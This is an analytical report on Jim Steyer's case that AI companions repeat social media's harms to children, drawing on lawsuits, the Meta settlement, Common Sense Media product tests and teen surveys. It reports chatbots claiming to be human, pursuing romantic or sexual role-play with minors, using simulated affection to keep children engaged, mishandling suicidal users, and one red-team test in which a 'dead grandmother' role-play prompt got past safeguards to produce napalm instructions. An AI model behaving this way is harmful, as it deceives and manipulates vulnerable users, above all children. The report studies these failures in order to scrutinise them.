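# Jim Steyer's argument that AI companions must not repeat social media's harms to children

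## Steyer's argument and the social media record behind it

Jim Steyer is chief executive of Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit he founded in 2003 that rates films, games, apps and AI products for parents and lobbies for laws to protect children online. He argues that technology companies harmed children through social media, that governments stepped in too late, and that both failures are now happening again with AI companions. Steyer is a lawyer by training. He founded an earlier advocacy group, Children Now, and teaches at Stanford, according to Aspen Ideas' *James Steyer*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids* (2025) put Common Sense Media's budget at $34 million, about half of it from philanthropy and just under a third from 21 business partners, including OpenAI. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation also help fund the group's Youth AI Safety Institute,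 which opened in May 2026 to test AI products against child-safety standards. Steyer says he tells such companies that his group will both work with them and criticise them.

An AI companion is a chatbot built or used mainly as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an assistant for many tasks, though users can also treat it as a companion. Engagement is how much and how often people use a product, which companies measure and try to increase. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that the user finds hard to give up or that displaces human contact.

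### How the argument changed

Steyer argued against social media before chatbots reached most children. In *Written Testimony of James P. Steyer* (December 2021), he told a House subcommittee that vulnerable children suffer an outsized share of the harm from online platforms and that action by Congress was long overdue. In May 2023 the US surgeon general issued an advisory on social media and young people's mental health. Steyer responded in Common Sense Media's *Statement on US Surgeon General’s Warning About the Impact of Social Media* (2023) by asking why companies should be free to target children if nobody could point to evidence that the products were safe. His later argument about AI depends on the same idea that companies bear the burden of proof.

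Steyer's July 2023 TIME essay, *When it Comes to AI, Let's Move Fast and Fix Things*, focused on different risks from his later pieces. He named data privacy as the chief risk to children, with Snapchat's chatbot as his example. He also warned about misinformation from ChatGPT and surveillance in schools, where facial recognition that misreads darker skin could lead to unfair suspensions. He did not mention friendship or romance with chatbots, but he was already comparing AI to social media. He called the release of AI a new "lab experiment" on society and predicted that government would again be slow. He wrote that with children "we should be absolutely sure that the benefits outweigh the risks", a standard few products of any kind would meet.

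By April 2025, Steyer was writing about AI companions specifically. In *Why AI ‘Companions’ Are Not Kids’ Friends*, Steyer (2025) announced the results of new risk assessments, Common Sense Media's published tests that rate how safe AI products are for children and teenagers. He concluded that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. His reasons included sexual role-play with supposed minors, dangerous advice, false claims to be real, and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or please the user even when that is harmful. He distinguished companions, which he wrote put acting like a virtual friend first, from "better-known AI tools like ChatGPT and Claude".

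Four months later, Steyer (2025) extended his objection to general-purpose chatbots. In *AI Companies' Race for Engagement Has a Body Count*, written after the reported deaths of a man who had been talking to a Meta chatbot and a teenager who had been using ChatGPT, he called any use of AI for companionship unacceptably risky for teenagers. This made his argument more consistent, since the harm he describes comes from the relationship and depends little on how the product is labeled. But it made his demand to keep minors from AI companionship much harder to enforce, because the same chatbot helps with homework. The August piece also gives his plainest statement of the companies' motive, which is that realistic conversation raises engagement and engagement brings profit. He compared the AI industry to cigarette makers and social media firms, and said another generation must not become "guinea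 pigs".

Steyer used the phrase again in January 2026, when Common Sense Media (2026) and OpenAI announced a joint California ballot measure. He said social media companies had treated children as "guinea pigs" and had contributed to a mental health crisis among young people in the United States and worldwide. This is a large causal claim, and he made it alongside OpenAI, whose chatbot he had criticised five months earlier.

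His May 2026 statement, in Common Sense Media's *Leaders Gather for Inaugural Copenhagen Youth AI Summit* (2026), is milder in tone. He cited a poll in which 8% of parents across four European countries were confident that AI companies put teenagers' safety first, and called for independent standards, real testing and clear accountability. That same month his head of AI, Bruce Reed, told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, that the country was making the same mistake again but that it was not too late.

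The slogan "social media on steroids" comes from coverage of a later Common Sense Media summit, which included Chelsea Clinton and the former surgeon general Vivek Murthy. Luscombe (2026) reported on the event for TIME on 30 October in *'Social Media on Steroids.' Advocates for Children Call for Guardrails Around AI*. The phrase appears in quotation marks in the headline, with no speaker named, and in none of Steyer's essays of 2023 and 2025. It fits his view, but there is no good reason to credit him with it.

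### The argument in four steps

Steyer never numbers his argument, but his texts fit together like this:

1. Social media harmed children.
2. The harm had two causes. Companies earned more when children used their products more, and governments regulated only after the products were everywhere.
3. AI companions carry the same incentive to raise engagement, and they add simulated affection from the product itself.
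4. Limits on children's use should therefore come before anyone has fully proved the harm.

Steps 1 and 3 are claims about past and expected harm. Step 4 and the part of step 2 about late regulation are claims about timing. A person can accept either kind of claim without the other. In *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and pediatrics at the University of Chicago, makes the timing claim almost by itself, saying that nobody should release a product on a population and find out afterwards whether it does damage. Reed's comparisons with drug trials and car crash tests are also about timing, and would apply to a new product for children even if Instagram had never existed.

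The objections also apply to different steps. The psychologist Candice Odgers disputes step 1, and Sameer Hinduja, who studies cyberbullying, disputes the scope of step 3. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, raises a problem for step 4. So does Ambrose (2026) in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Ambrose accepts that some harms are documented but objects that legislators are copying social media rules that did not work, including bans and age verification, which requires proof of age such as an identity document.

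However, the two kinds of claim are partly linked. Step 4 is persuasive mainly because of the belief that waiting to regulate social media was a serious mistake. If social media did little damage, regulating it early would have been the mistake, and its history would be a reason not to regulate AI early.

The dates support Steyer's point that protections for children come late. Meta bought Instagram in 2012 and gave it teen accounts in 2024. OpenAI introduced teen accounts in August 2026, about four years after it launched ChatGPT. These accounts rule out romantic chats and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings for the user. Huamani and Ortutay describe AI companies as moving somewhat faster than social media companies did, perhaps because of the scrutiny of social media, which suggests that the pattern is not repeating exactly. Still, a child who was 13 when ChatGPT appeared was about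 17 before those protections existed.

### What the Meta settlement shows

The most prominent recent event in favour of step 1 is Meta's settlement of claims by 48 states over harm to minors on Facebook and Instagram. Meta settled on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, California. PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* reports that Meta put the total at $18 billion. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives a figure of up to $17 billion for the states over ten years.

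Calvert (2026) explains in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that Meta is holding back about $5.3 billion of the settlement unless Google (for YouTube) and TikTok make three similar product changes and each pay a similar sum. If they don't, the states get less than $13 billion. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani report in *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES* that two states stayed out: New Mexico, which had already won its own trial against Meta, and Florida, whose attorney general thought the terms too soft.

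The main changes for users under 18 are these:

- They get two hours a day by default across Facebook and Instagram, and only a parent can lift the limit. It drops to one hour if other platforms agree to similar terms.
- The apps close to them by default from midnight to 6am, or from 10pm to 7am if other platforms join.
- Notifications stop overnight and during school hours. Counts of likes and reactions disappear, as do filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
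- They can choose a feed that no algorithm has personalised.
- Meta must improve its age assurance, which means any method of establishing a user's age or age range, from estimation to identity checks. An independent auditor will check compliance and can take concerns to the attorneys general.

Several of these terms deal with the kind of design Steyer had long blamed. In an undated op-ed for The Information, he said that endless scroll, autoplay and push alerts keep children hooked, and asked why social media had escaped safety rules like those for cars and toys.

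The attorney general's account of the terms includes no admission of fault. Meta (2026) presented the agreement as "building on our longstanding efforts to empower parents and support teens". The California news site Stocktonia reported that Nick Melvoin, a member of the Los Angeles school board, sees an "implicit admission of addiction" in the product changes. His district has its own case pending against social media companies. His inference is weak, because four states alone were seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties at the Oakland trial, and Meta had reason to pay less than a tenth of that whatever it believed about its products.

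Even a verdict might have left step 1 open. Calvert lists three groups of allegations: that Meta deceived the public about risks, that it used features that induce compulsive use in minors, and that it collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. A court could find for the states on the first and third without deciding whether Instagram makes teenagers depressed. The second is closer to that question, but a court could find that the features induce compulsive use without finding that they cause mental illness.

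The evidence behind the case is more informative than the payment. According to EPIC, a US privacy group, the states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and messages, which showed that the company understood the risks its design choices posed to minors. This supports step 2 well but step 1 only partly, since knowing that a feature is risky for some users does not show how many children it harmed.

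### Haidt and Odgers on the harm

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist and the author of *The Anxious Generation*, holds that growing up on social media damaged a whole generation's mental health. His evidence is largely about trends over time. According to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on the Hyper Connected and the Hyper Lonely* (2026), he pointed at Davos in January 2026 to a doubling since 2012 in feelings of meaninglessness among 18-year-olds. He explains the harm by arguing that children need physical, in-person contact to develop and that platforms cannot substitute for it. He would keep children off social media until 16. He also told Huamani and Ortutay that he has long thought AI "a much bigger threat to children even than social media", mainly because of attachments to chatbots and the habit of letting them do one's thinking.

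Odgers, a developmental psychologist, interprets the same period differently. Masnick (2026), in *Adults Broke The Internet, And They’re Trying To Fix It*, quotes her TED talk at length and with strong approval. Youth suicide risk in the United States has risen since 2008, she says, but adult suicide has risen since 1999, and the mental health of the adults who care for a child is the most important predictor of the child's own. Between 2011 and 2021, the rate of drug overdoses among parents more than doubled. Meanwhile, teenage violence, drinking and pregnancy fell to historic lows. She says the data show no significant effect of social media on boys, and that the link among girls exists because those who are already struggling and lack support go online more.

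The overdose figures have the same weakness as Haidt's figures on meaninglessness. Both show a trend that rose at the same time as another, which is weak evidence of a link because many things rose in those years. The figures are also American, while Steyer's claim is about the whole world. The finding about girls matters more because, if distress drives use, surveys in which heavy users are unhappier are weak evidence of what the use did to them. However, Masnick gives no numbers for this finding, and an average effect near zero is compatible with serious harm to a small group of vulnerable children.

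Haidt has begun to separate the question of whether social media explains the decline of a generation from the question of whether the products in their current form are safe for children. Steyer's argument depends only on the second question, and the internal documents are fairly strong evidence for his position on it, at least regarding risk. In his January 2026 statement, Steyer also took a side on the first question, which remains unresolved.

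### How far the comparison carries over to chatbots

Hinduja (2026), in *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*, argues that rules designed for dangerous people do not fit general-purpose chatbots. He says that thirty years of online child safety policy grew from the question of who is talking to the child. On social media the danger was another person, such as a predator or a bully, but with a chatbot there is nobody on the other end. Hinduja still thinks chatbots can do harm. In a national survey he ran with Justin Patchin, nearly half of teenage users of conversational chatbots reported at least one harmful experience, from misinformation to the promotion of self-harm.

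Hinduja makes an exception for companion and role-play apps, which companies build to simulate a lasting personal relationship, and he wants the strongest safeguards for them. He also observes that a teenager who talks to any assistant for long enough can drift from homework into confiding in it, so he thinks the law should look at how a system behaves late in a long conversation. On both points he is close to the position Steyer reached in August 2025. They disagree about the remedy, because Hinduja expects that broad bans would send teenagers to services with no safeguards.

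Kreps objects that limits would deprive teenagers of AI's benefits. She told Huamani and Ortutay that it is "much easier to point to the upsides" of AI for teenagers than of social media, since they use it for tutoring and legitimate homework help. A two-hour cap or a night-time block, the core of the Meta settlement, therefore makes less sense for a chatbot. Usage figures from the Pew Research Center partly support her. About 64% of US teenagers have used chatbots, most often to look things up or get help with schoolwork, while about 12% have used them for emotional support or advice. Hinduja and Patchin found a far higher share for emotional support, 49%, but they counted only teenagers who use conversational AI.

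Steyer can answer both of them. Hinduja's contrast describes only part of what went wrong with social media. The states' case against Meta was largely about design features that induced compulsive use, regardless of who was posting. Steyer draws on that part of the record, and a company can build for compulsive use with or without other people in the product. A companion removes the stranger, but the software itself professes affection, so any attachment is to the product the company profits from. The benefits Kreps lists belong to tutoring and homework. A limit on romantic or best-friend behaviour towards minors would barely affect them, and OpenAI's teen accounts suggest that a company can restrict that behaviour while keeping the educational uses.

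The shared incentive in this answer is plausible, but Steyer mostly asserts it. In Marketplace's *What do generative AI and social media have in common?*, Nathan Sanders of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said only that hazards that are profitable for social media firms might be profitable for AI firms too. A company that sells subscriptions needs its users to come back, but it does not earn more from each extra hour of conversation the way a company selling advertisements can. The answer also gives up much of the support that Steyer gets from the social media record. If the danger of a companion comes from its simulated affection, nothing that happened on Instagram can establish that danger, and step 3 needs evidence from children who used chatbots for company.

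## Lawsuits and reported deaths

Steyer's August 2025 essay relies on the deaths of Thongbue Wongbandue, 76, and Adam Raine, 16. Less than three weeks later, his colleague Robbie Torney also cited two lawsuits against Character.AI, one over the death of a 14-year-old in Florida and one on behalf of a 17-year-old in Texas. In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), he told a Senate subcommittee that this was "real harm already documented". Chat logs exist for all four cases, but no jury has ruled on any of them, and most of what the public knows comes from the families and their lawyers.

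### The Florida suit and the free-speech defence

Character.AI is an app where users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters or celebrities. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both men had earlier built chatbots. She alleged that her son became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew to his bedroom and quit his basketball team. She also alleged that the company designed its characters to pass for people.

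The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida reproduces several chats from Garcia's complaint. In one, a character modelled on a Game of Thrones queen asks Sewell to stay faithful to her and ignore other women. Another contains sexualised role-play. Moments before his death, he asked the character what she would think if he came home to her right then, and she urged him to.

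These logs are good evidence that the app carried on a romance with a 14-year-old, which is the conduct Steyer objects to. The last exchange is harder to interpret because neither side mentions death, and the software may simply have been continuing a love story. That interpretation barely helps the company, because an app that cannot distinguish a farewell from role-play is dangerous for a teenager in crisis.

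The complaint includes a detail relevant to Steyer's comparison with social media. It says a therapist diagnosed Sewell with anxiety and a mood disorder and, not knowing about Character.AI, thought social media was the cause. Garcia argues that the therapist blamed the wrong product. The episode also shows how hard it is, even for a professional who has met the child, to tell which of several influences did the damage.

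Character.AI's main defence was the First Amendment. "The medium makes no difference", its lawyer wrote in a motion to dismiss quoted by Courthouse News. The company pointed to earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons.

Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss the case on that ground in May 2025. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but found that its lawyers had not explained why words strung together by a large language model are speech. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners leave a decision to an AI system. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She did not rule that chatbot output has no protection, and a later court with a fuller record could find that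 it is speech.

Free-speech advocates objected even to the narrow version. The campaign group FIRE called the judge's analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that she got the question wrong. Their objection is reasonable, because if users have a right to receive ideas, it is not obvious why that right should depend on who or what chose the words.

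The company also argued that its app was a service, which would have put it outside product liability law. Conway separated the ideas expressed in the chats from the design of the app, and let Garcia sue over the design. Garcia's complaints included the lack of age checks or a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to screen out indecent content. Conway discussed, among other precedents, a 2023 ruling in the federal litigation over social media addiction, which had treated some platform features as comparable to physical products. So lawyers have already applied the theory used against Instagram to chatbots. It fits chatbots less neatly because mannerisms such as a character's nervous stutter are made of words, unlike endless scroll.

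Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She made no finding about what caused Sewell's death, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

Those allegations will no longer go to trial. In *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, Duffy reported for CNN that a filing of 7 January 2026 showed a settlement with all the defendants, who had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not public. In *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, Nolan (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

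Character.AI then filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The suits were probably part of the reason, but the company was also competing with ChatGPT and Gemini. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names the buyer as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which bid more than $32 million and plans to keep the app running. The sale excludes accounts belonging to under-18s. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

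### The Texas suit

The Texas case involves the same app, but the boy at its centre is alive. His family alleges that a chatbot encouraged him to harm himself and, when his parents limited his screen time, suggested that killing them would be a reasonable response. In the message that the family's lawyers published, the chatbot wrote that it was not surprised by news stories about children who kill their parents after years of abuse, and that it had no hope for his parents. This is an appalling thing to send to an angry teenager, but it is less direct than the family's allegation, because it hints at killing the parents without telling him to do it.

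The boy's mother gave up her anonymity to speak at the same Senate hearing as Torney. In her testimony (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025), she described her son as a "high-functioning child with autism" who downloaded the app in 2023 and became a target of grooming and psychological abuse. She also said that Character.AI had pushed the dispute into arbitration, relying on terms her son had accepted at 15 that capped its liability at $100. That defence does not address whether the chats harmed him. Nolan lists the case among those the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so it too ended without a finding on the facts.

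These two suits fit Steyer's argument best. Both concern minors, and both concern an app whose whole purpose is conversation with invented characters.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's case fits less well because he was using ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. According to Torney, he began with schoolwork, then asked about college majors and careers, and eventually confided in it about his feelings and the meaning of life. He died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach" and kept discussing suicide with him instead of ending the conversation and getting him help. Their complaint, which quotes his chats at length, also alleges that OpenAI's own monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. Torney adds that Adam had a paid account, so OpenAI held payment details that could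 have helped it reach his family, but had no system for doing so.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the court, the company argued that he had been at risk for years before he used the product, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if the last point is true, it may not help OpenAI much, because a safeguard has failed if the chatbot tells someone to seek help 100 times and carries on with the same conversation. On the day Adam's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

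The case is still open. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated it with 12 others, including one over a murder-suicide, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August another judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). This is an early step, and a verdict is probably a long way off.

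*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed over two days in October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly allege that OpenAI deceived parents and others by telling them its products were safe when they were not. They also allege that the company used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to raise engagement and build dependency. This is close to Steyer's account, and Bernard and Hendrix note that it closely resembles the earlier cases against Meta. These claims are still allegations, and some of the prosecutors making them have just seen Meta pay billions.

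The Raine case supports Steyer's later, wider objection to using any chatbot as a confidant. Torney's definition of an AI companion reflects this objection by including ChatGPT whenever someone uses it for emotional support. But a ban on companion apps would not have kept Adam away from a homework tool. The central failure his parents allege is a bad response to a suicidal user, which could happen with a chatbot that never professed affection for anyone. Ending such conversations and alerting a parent would be more direct remedies.

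### Wongbandue and Meta's chatbot rules

Thongbue Wongbandue had cognitive impairments after a stroke. According to Steyer's account of a Reuters investigation, a Meta chatbot acted as a romantic interest, repeatedly told him it was a real person, and gave him a door code for an apartment in New York. He set out to meet the woman he thought was real, fell while hurrying to catch a train, and died. The messages support his family's account of how the chatbot deceived him. His daughter thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. She may well be right, but no court has examined the question.

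He was an adult who died in an accident, and no age limit would have protected him. His death is therefore weak evidence about the risks to children, and much better evidence for a rule that chatbots must never claim to be human, whoever the user is. Steyer partly concedes this when he writes that vulnerable people of all ages are at risk.

The internal Meta guidelines that Reuters obtained in the same investigation are more relevant to Steyer's case about minors. The document, which was more than 200 pages long, allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and included sample replies that described physical intimacy. Steyer describes this as permission for "explicit" role-play, a somewhat stronger claim than the excerpts he quotes support. The guidelines also allowed chatbots to give false information, such as that crystals can treat advanced colon cancer.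 According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the guidelines.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It told Reuters that the passages on romance with children were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them. Several departments had approved the text, so "erroneous" is hard to accept as a full explanation. Later that month, after a Senate inquiry began, Meta changed how its chatbots respond to teenagers.

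The guidelines are the best evidence in any of these cases that a company permitted the behaviour Steyer condemns, because they come from the company and do not depend on a plaintiff's account. They do not show how many children had such conversations or what happened to those children.

### What case reports can and cannot show

A single chat log is enough to prove that a safeguard failed, for example if it shows an app carrying on a romance with a 14-year-old. Internal documents can similarly prove what a company knew or allowed. The evidence on both points is fairly strong, and that may be enough for someone who, like Steyer, puts the burden of proof on companies.

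Case reports are poor evidence of how often harm occurs. Families sue after serious harm, and their lawyers publish the worst messages. Cases where a chatbot helped, for example by persuading a teenager to talk to a parent, don't lead to lawsuits.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had just over 800 million weekly users that month, so the estimate comes to about 1.2 million people a week. It covers users of all ages and depends on OpenAI's own detection methods.

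A product with so many users will have many who were suicidal before they opened it, and some of them may have received useful help, so the 1.2 million figure is not a count of people harmed. The small number of lawsuits doesn't show that harm is rare, either. If one in a hundred of those 1.2 million people got a reply that made things worse, that would be 12,000 people a week, nearly all of whom would never appear in a court filing. The true rate could be far lower or higher, and it can't be estimated from the lawsuits.

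They also cannot show whether a particular death would have happened anyway. Sewell's decline began after he downloaded the app, which is some evidence that the app contributed, but many mental illnesses first appear in adolescence. OpenAI argues that Adam's troubles began before he used ChatGPT. Even if they did, ChatGPT could still have made his death more likely. To estimate the size of such an effect, researchers would need to compare chatbot users with similar people who used chatbots less or not at all.

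## Product tests, surveys and experiments on emotional dependence

Steyer thinks sycophancy and false claims to be real make a child attached to an AI companion, and that this attachment keeps the child coming back. Torney adds that chatbots constantly validate users' feelings and ask follow-up questions to prolong conversations. Testers can check whether a chatbot behaves this way, surveys can show how many children turn to chatbots for company, and experiments can show whether doing so makes them lonely or dependent.

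### The companion tests of April 2025

Common Sense Media tested Character.AI, Nomi and Replika with psychiatrists from Brainstorm, a mental health lab at Stanford's medical school, and rated all three an unacceptable risk for under-18s. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of Character.AI describes how testers set up accounts modelled on teenagers and adults, including 14-year-olds and a 17-year-old girl. They then tried to draw out sexual talk, violence, manipulation, abuse, misinformation, and encouragement of drug use or self-harm.

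In text chats, the app refused many sexual prompts from teen accounts and generally answered obvious signs of self-harm with a suicide hotline or another suitable reply. When some testers switched to voice, these safeguards seemed to stop working. One companion would engage in sexual role-play with a tester who had said they were 14. Another gave napalm-making instructions that the text filter had blocked.

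The results on attachment are the most relevant to Steyer's explanation. In several exchanges on every test account, a companion claimed to be real, to have feelings or to do human things, although companions also said many times that they were not human. When a tester posing as a 14-year-old asked a companion whether it dreamed about them, it said it did, quite often, and described holding them close.

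Common Sense Media called the harms "easily replicated" but published only examples, without failure rates. Some of its prompts were contrived, such as a request for a napalm recipe that asked the chatbot to play a dead grandmother who used to recite it at bedtime. Prompts like that show what a determined teenager could get out of the app, which may be very different from what most teenagers see. The chatbot's claims to be real are better evidence, because testers got them with simple questions that a lonely 14-year-old might well ask.

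ParentsTogether Action (2025), another advocacy group, got similar results when it tested Character.AI with child accounts. It logged 173 instances of what it called emotional manipulation and addiction. Chatbots demanded more of the child's time and claimed to feel abandoned while the child was away. Of all the tests, this one matches Steyer's explanation most closely, because the chatbots used simulated affection to discourage the child from leaving.

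Of the three apps, only Character.AI admitted teenagers, so the results for Nomi and Replika mostly describe what a child could reach by lying about their age. The testers said a fake birthdate was enough to get in. In a news story republished by Egypt Independent, Nomi's Alex Cardinell supported stronger age checks if they kept users anonymous, and said adults had found meaningful support in the app, including with mental health problems.

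Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to minors in November 2025, as Michael Robb of Common Sense Media notes in a presentation. The April 2025 results are therefore good evidence of what the company offered teenagers then, but not of what it officially offers them now.

### Later tests of general-purpose chatbots

Common Sense Media then tested chatbots that far more children use and began publishing some failure rates. In August 2025 it reported on Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram and WhatsApp. According to Torney, only about one in five conversations led to an appropriate crisis response, even when the tester's messages clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm. The chatbot also brought up suicide plans again in later conversations without prompting. Torney told senators that The Washington Post had corroborated many of these results, and that his team was still getting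 harmful replies on 12 September, after Meta said it had fixed the problems. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) also rated xAI's Grok unsafe for teenagers, because it was poor at identifying under-18s and often produced sexual and violent material.

*AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports tests that Common Sense Media and Brainstorm ran on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, covering 13 mental health conditions. The testers used teen accounts for all except Claude, which Anthropic restricts to adults. The chatbots had improved significantly at handling explicit talk of suicide. But they did much worse in long conversations, where the tester revealed symptoms gradually, and they often missed signs of psychosis, mania or an eating disorder. Torney says long conversations cause problems because they push the safety instructions out of the model's working memory. Common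 Sense Media concluded that teenagers should not use any of the four for emotional support, but acknowledged that it had not measured any effect on teenagers' mental health.

The best-designed of these tests is the most recent. It covers ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's name for the teen accounts it introduced in August 2026. Testers had already run their prompts on ChatGPT that summer, and they ran the same prompts again after the launch, more than 4,000 in all. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the result an unacceptable risk:

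- After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought a conversation called for.
- It refused explicit sexual role-play, as OpenAI had promised.
- It still talked like a friend when the tester treated it like a person.
- More than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account sent no alert when testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations did.
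- Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after the tester claimed to be 13.

Some of the protections got worse with the launch. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that the teen version had largely dropped follow-up questions but kept other wording that invited users to stay, even in a crisis. OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work. That may be fair for the parental alerts, since a new test account looks different from one a teenager has used for months, although a teenager in crisis can also open a new account.

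These results only partly support the idea that OpenAI has already shown how to separate companionship from homework help. The company seems to have restricted sexual role-play much more reliably than friendship. The one-in-four figure calls for caution because it is a share of the testers' prompts, not of real teenagers' conversations.

Chatbots have thus become better at handling the most explicit dangers, but they still handle subtler ones poorly. The ratings are a bad guide to progress because the tests probably changed along with the chatbots. Common Sense Media rated Claude "minimal risk" in 2024, according to Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024), and "moderate" by May 2026. Over the same period, ChatGPT went from high risk to unacceptable.

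There is also some evidence that an app's design affects its risk to teens. In May 2026 Common Sense Media tested five AI therapy apps in more than 3,100 exchanges. *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) rated one of the most popular apps unacceptable, but also described a safer design. If that design works, the danger comes less from talking to software about feelings than from how companies build the software.

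### Funding and independence

The Youth AI Safety Institute now runs these tests. Hendrix reports that it has a budget of $20 million a year, with money from Pinterest, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and philanthropies. Bruce Reed, who leads the institute, told him that the companies have no say in the tests, the results or what it publishes. According to the institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, companies see the findings before publication and can point out factual errors, but can't approve or edit the text.

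The ratings show little sign that funding has made the institute more lenient. It gave ChatGPT its worst rating five months after announcing the OpenAI Foundation as a funder. Claude, made by another funder, has the mildest rating of the main chatbots, which is a reason for some suspicion, but the November 2025 report was as firm about Claude as about the other three.

A bias in the opposite direction seems more likely, because Common Sense Media lobbies for limits on AI companions and alarming results help it do so. Its April 2025 press release, *AI Companions Decoded*, announced both the test results and its support for bills in California and New York. The Character.AI assessment also states as fact that a companion encouraged a 14-year-old to take his own life, a stronger claim than the published chats support.

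Reed said in May 2026 that the institute "is not going to do advocacy" and that Common Sense Media would continue to push for laws. Yet in October the institute called on OpenAI in its assessment to pause marketing ChatGPT for Teens and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT, which is hard to distinguish from advocacy.

None of this makes the transcripts false, and other testers can try the same prompts. The overall ratings deserve more caution because, as the institute says, they rest on its researchers' judgment rather than a formula. It would help if the institute published all its prompts and replies so that outsiders could score them.

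### What surveys say about use

Common Sense Media's most quoted figure is that 72% of US teenagers have used an AI companion. It comes from Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a nationally representative survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17. That looks hard to square with Pew's 12% for emotional support, but the two figures answer different questions:

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share | Share of whom |
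|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | Having used an AI companion at least once | 72% | All teenagers |
| Robb and Mann | Using one for emotional or mental health support | 12% | All teenagers |
| Pew | Having used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | About 12% | All teenagers |
| Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) | Having used AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | 37% | AI users aged 9 to 17 |
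| Hinduja and Patchin | Having used conversational AI for emotional support | 49% | Teenage users of conversational AI |

Robb and Mann told respondents that AI companions are "like digital friends or characters" they can talk with whenever they want. Their examples included chatting about your day and role-playing with characters from a favourite show, and they counted ChatGPT if someone used it as a companion. The 72% would therefore include a teenager who had talked to an AI cartoon character only once, for ten minutes.

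In the same survey, 758 of the 1,060 teenagers, or nearly three-quarters, had tried a companion, broadly defined. About 127, or 12% of all the teenagers, said they used companions for emotional or mental health support, which is roughly one in six of those who had ever tried one. Another 9% of all the teenagers used one as a friend or best friend, and 8% for romantic or flirtatious conversation. The most common reasons for use were entertainment and curiosity.

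Counting children who don't use AI lowers the 37% to about 32% of everyone in the 2026 survey. Pew found that 64% of teenagers use chatbots. If Hinduja and Patchin's 49% applied to that group, it would be about 31% of all teenagers, though this calculation is rough because the surveys used different definitions. Wording and timing probably explain the remaining gap between 12% and about 30%, since discussing a personal problem covers more than seeking emotional support.

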